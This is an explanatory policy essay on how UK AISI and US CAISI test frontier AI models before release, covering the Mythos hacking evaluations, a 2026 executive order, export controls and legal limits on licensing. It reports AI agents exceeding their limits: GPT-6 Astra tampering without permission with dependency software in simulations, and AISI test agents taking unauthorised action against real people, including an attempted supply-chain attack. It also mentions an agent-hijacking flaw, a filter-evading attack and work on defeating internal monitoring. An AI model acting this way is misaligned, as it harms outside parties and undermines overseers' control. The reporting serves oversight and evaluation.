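UK AISI began work in November 2023 and evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and late that year the two governments jointly tested a model from each company before its release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

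The testers often get much more access than customers do. Developers frequently give CAISSI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part in the tests. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and internal policy guidance for work on biological misuse. The work began in May and was not tied to any one launch, so it was closer to continuous engagement than to a single test before release.

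CAISI used its access to find flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CyberScoop reported that an attacker who combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique could take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but it found these flaws after launch, when customers were already exposed to them.

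US CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of the filters described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. One attack disguised harmful requests so well that Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of patching a single vulnerability. The companies and agencies all have an interest in calling these projects a success, but a specific flaw with a known fix is better evidence than general praise.

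The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some safeguards are stronger than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released only six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as the other's. A government that asked developers only whether their models had safeguards would have missed that difference.

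### What Britain learned about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from general release. UK AISI tested it in two ways, the simpler of which required it to break into systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. Mythos completed 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

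The harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

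UK AISI concluded from these results only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, because the simulated network had no security team and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on computing power. UK AISI planned tests with active defences, and by the autumn GPT-6 Astra was breaking into a hardened network.

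In May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, though the first success at Cooling Tower also suggests real improvement. An approval based on the April results might have been out of date within weeks.

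Governments can also use repeated testing to estimate how long a restriction would delay access to a capability. In July the AI Security Institute reported that the hacking skills of recent downloadable models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If officials had blocked the release of a closed model because of its hacking skills, anyone might have been able to download a model with similar skills about half a year later.

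One team of British testers tries to defeat the monitoring that developers use inside their companies, which is relevant to internal deployment. Another team found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered, without permission, with software that other programs depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its own routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and in October described improvements to its security. A regulator that runs dangerous tests itself therefore needs containment at least as good as a developer's, which is expensive.

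Incidents like this have raised the question of whether Britain should make testing compulsory. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### How the White House came to control releases

Mythos led the White House to take a larger role in decisions about AI. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing in classified facilities. White House officials had the announcement taken down later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

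Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order that would have asked developers for 90 days' access to their models before release. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, on 2 June, President Trump signed a version that limited this access to 30 days (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

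Under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get access, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that the section setting out this process does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

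Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Universities, hospitals and banks that had built services on the models lost access without warning.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 that the White House had requested. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, that the White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models for review.

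The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) that an official had confirmed this but given no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

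Since then the administration has shifted more of the work to the companies. Trump called the accord he signed with six of them on 29 September "morally binding" and praised their "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Under the accord, a committee of each company's own board evaluates the auditors' reports. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies comply, so it may learn little from these audits.

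### What the American reviews can teach officials

The federal framework should help the government learn about hacking, the area where pre-release tests work best. The NSA knows a great deal about how real attackers work, much of it secret. But the classified benchmark measures only hacking, so a model with ordinary hacking skills and an unusual ability to design biological viruses would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

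The order also provides for access to a model but not to the developer's records, so officials would not necessarily learn about earlier tests or problems during internal deployment. The 30 days come before the model goes to outside partners, but employees may have been using it for months by then.

Test results may also have had little influence on the decisions. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the shutdown, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration didn't know what a company would have to do to satisfy it.

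That uncertainty weakens the main reason an approval gate brings out information. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't tell which test would help its case, and may do better by building relationships with the right officials.

The NSA's double role is a separate problem. Its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the assessments. This would take extra time, but the centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved.

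The FDA also sets standards and judges drugs against them, but it publishes those standards, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that hacks well, and this interest could influence its advice about who should get the model first. Tillipman would leave the public standards to CAISI, let accredited outsiders do much of the testing, and have the NSA supply the secret details in a confidential annex.

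### Whether the knowledge lasts

The FDA became expert partly because its reviewers read applications from many companies over many years. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, and it has seen models from all the leading American developers, but it has been much less stable than the FDA was.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were to report to two officials there, including Sean Cairncross, the national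 cyber director who had implemented the June order. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Cairncross lost his job in November.

People disagree about whether moving CAISSI closer to the president will help. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some outsiders think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. If CAISSI had been closer to the president in June, its tests might have had more influence. But testers who work closely with political decision-makers may find it harder to report unwelcome results.

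CAISSI has also published much less since June, when Cairncross and other officials told it to stop releasing model assessments while they implemented the order. It kept testing, and in July UK AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. There are good reasons to keep attack methods and test questions secret, but outside experts cannot correct results they never see. A new director or administration will also know only what the staff wrote down and kept.

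UK AISI has built a more durable record. Until the end of 2025 it shared its results mainly within government and with companies, but it now publishes many of its findings, including its failures. Some of its testing software is also free for anyone to use. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI, according to Transformer, though CAISSI may have reported some privately. UK AISI also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

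The British system still depends on the goodwill of foreign companies. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

### A voluntary scheme or a licence?

The White House says participation is voluntary, and the executive order supports this on paper. Leading developers welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

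Tillipman offers less flattering reasons for the companies' enthusiasm. They could help write the details, and a voluntary scheme gives them a good argument against a compulsory one. They also want to sell to the government. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute, the administration had declared Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other developers had seen what could happen to a company that quarrelled with the government. Agencies could also favour bidders whose models had been reviewed, and later require the review, as happened with security checks for cloud services.

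The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme "'voluntary' in name only". It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can decide in secret who gets a powerful model and when. For example, officials could count one political party as a trusted partner and refuse the other, or delay a model that competed with a company in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect a real one because the criteria are unpublished.

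Others worry more about delay. Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), approved of the order's rejection of licensing. But he warned that reviews could become a bottleneck only rich, established companies can get through, and that a future administration might use them to pressure developers over lawful content. He doubts that each new model adds enough danger to justify its own review, because models' hacking skills seem to improve gradually.

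The British results partly support Stout. Mythos completed an average of six more steps than its predecessor, which is a large improvement but still a gradual one. But an attacker must complete all 32 steps to take over the network, so a gradual rise in skill can produce a sudden rise in harm.

De Mooy considers early review reasonable in principle and judges the scheme by whether developers could predict how it will work. It is less predictable than drug approval.

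| What a company would want to know | FDA drug review | Federal AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which products does it cover? | New drugs | Models above a classified level of hacking ability |
| What evidence is enough? | Published standards and guidance | No published standard |
| How long does it take? | Usually six or ten months after acceptance | Up to 30 days of access, with no public rule on what follows |
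| Who may use the product early? | Mainly patients in trials, under published rules | Trusted partners, with no published criteria |
| How can a company challenge a decision? | Within the FDA, then in court | The order provides no way |

De Mooy wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would also recreate the weakness of the 1938 drug law, under which a drug gained approval if an overworked agency did not act.

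### What American law would allow

A formal gate would need a basis in statute, because an executive order can't create a licensing system or new penalties unless an existing law provides for them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him that power. This limit on executive power is one reason the June order relies on cooperation.

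The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes export controls. The rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A public AI service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may explain why an export control also cut off Americans' access to Anthropic's models. The Act exempts export control decisions from most of the court review that agency actions ordinarily face, though a company could still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

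A permanent gate based on export law would be easier to challenge in court than a 19-day shutdown. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. Whether to control the release of every powerful AI model in the country is probably such a question. Congress could remove this objection by passing a law that created the gate, but the law would still have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

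Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that a mathematician's encryption code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer code. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

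If releasing a model is speech, a gate looks like a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts almost never accept. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In one well-known exception, a judge in 1979 blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb on national security grounds, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

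The case law on film censorship would create a further difficulty. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment. In drug approval, by contrast, the company has the burden of proof. If courts applied the *Freedman* rule to AI, a regulator could still review models before release, but it would have to prove its case to a judge to block one.

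The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what a product does. Nobody thinks the FDA restricts speech by keeping an unsafe drug off the market, and a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whatever opinions it expresses. This argument seems strong for hacking tests and for models that run on the developer's computers. It is weaker for downloadable weights, which researchers publish partly to share knowledge. A gate that judged a chatbot's political answers, as China's does, would almost certainly fail in court.

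These limits can apply even to a scheme that is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor notices listing books the commission considered objectionable. The commission had no power to ban the books, but police officers followed up on the notices. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship by intimidation. A developer might make a similar argument about a request to delay a model's release, but it would have to prove coercion and sue a government that may be one of its largest customers.

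Companies might also object to handing over trade secrets. The US Supreme Court considered this objection in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about the data that companies must submit before they can sell a pesticide. It ruled that the government may use and disclose such data if the company knew the conditions when it applied, but may owe the company compensation if the government had promised secrecy. An AI law would therefore need to state, before any company applies, which parts of an application officials may share and with whom.
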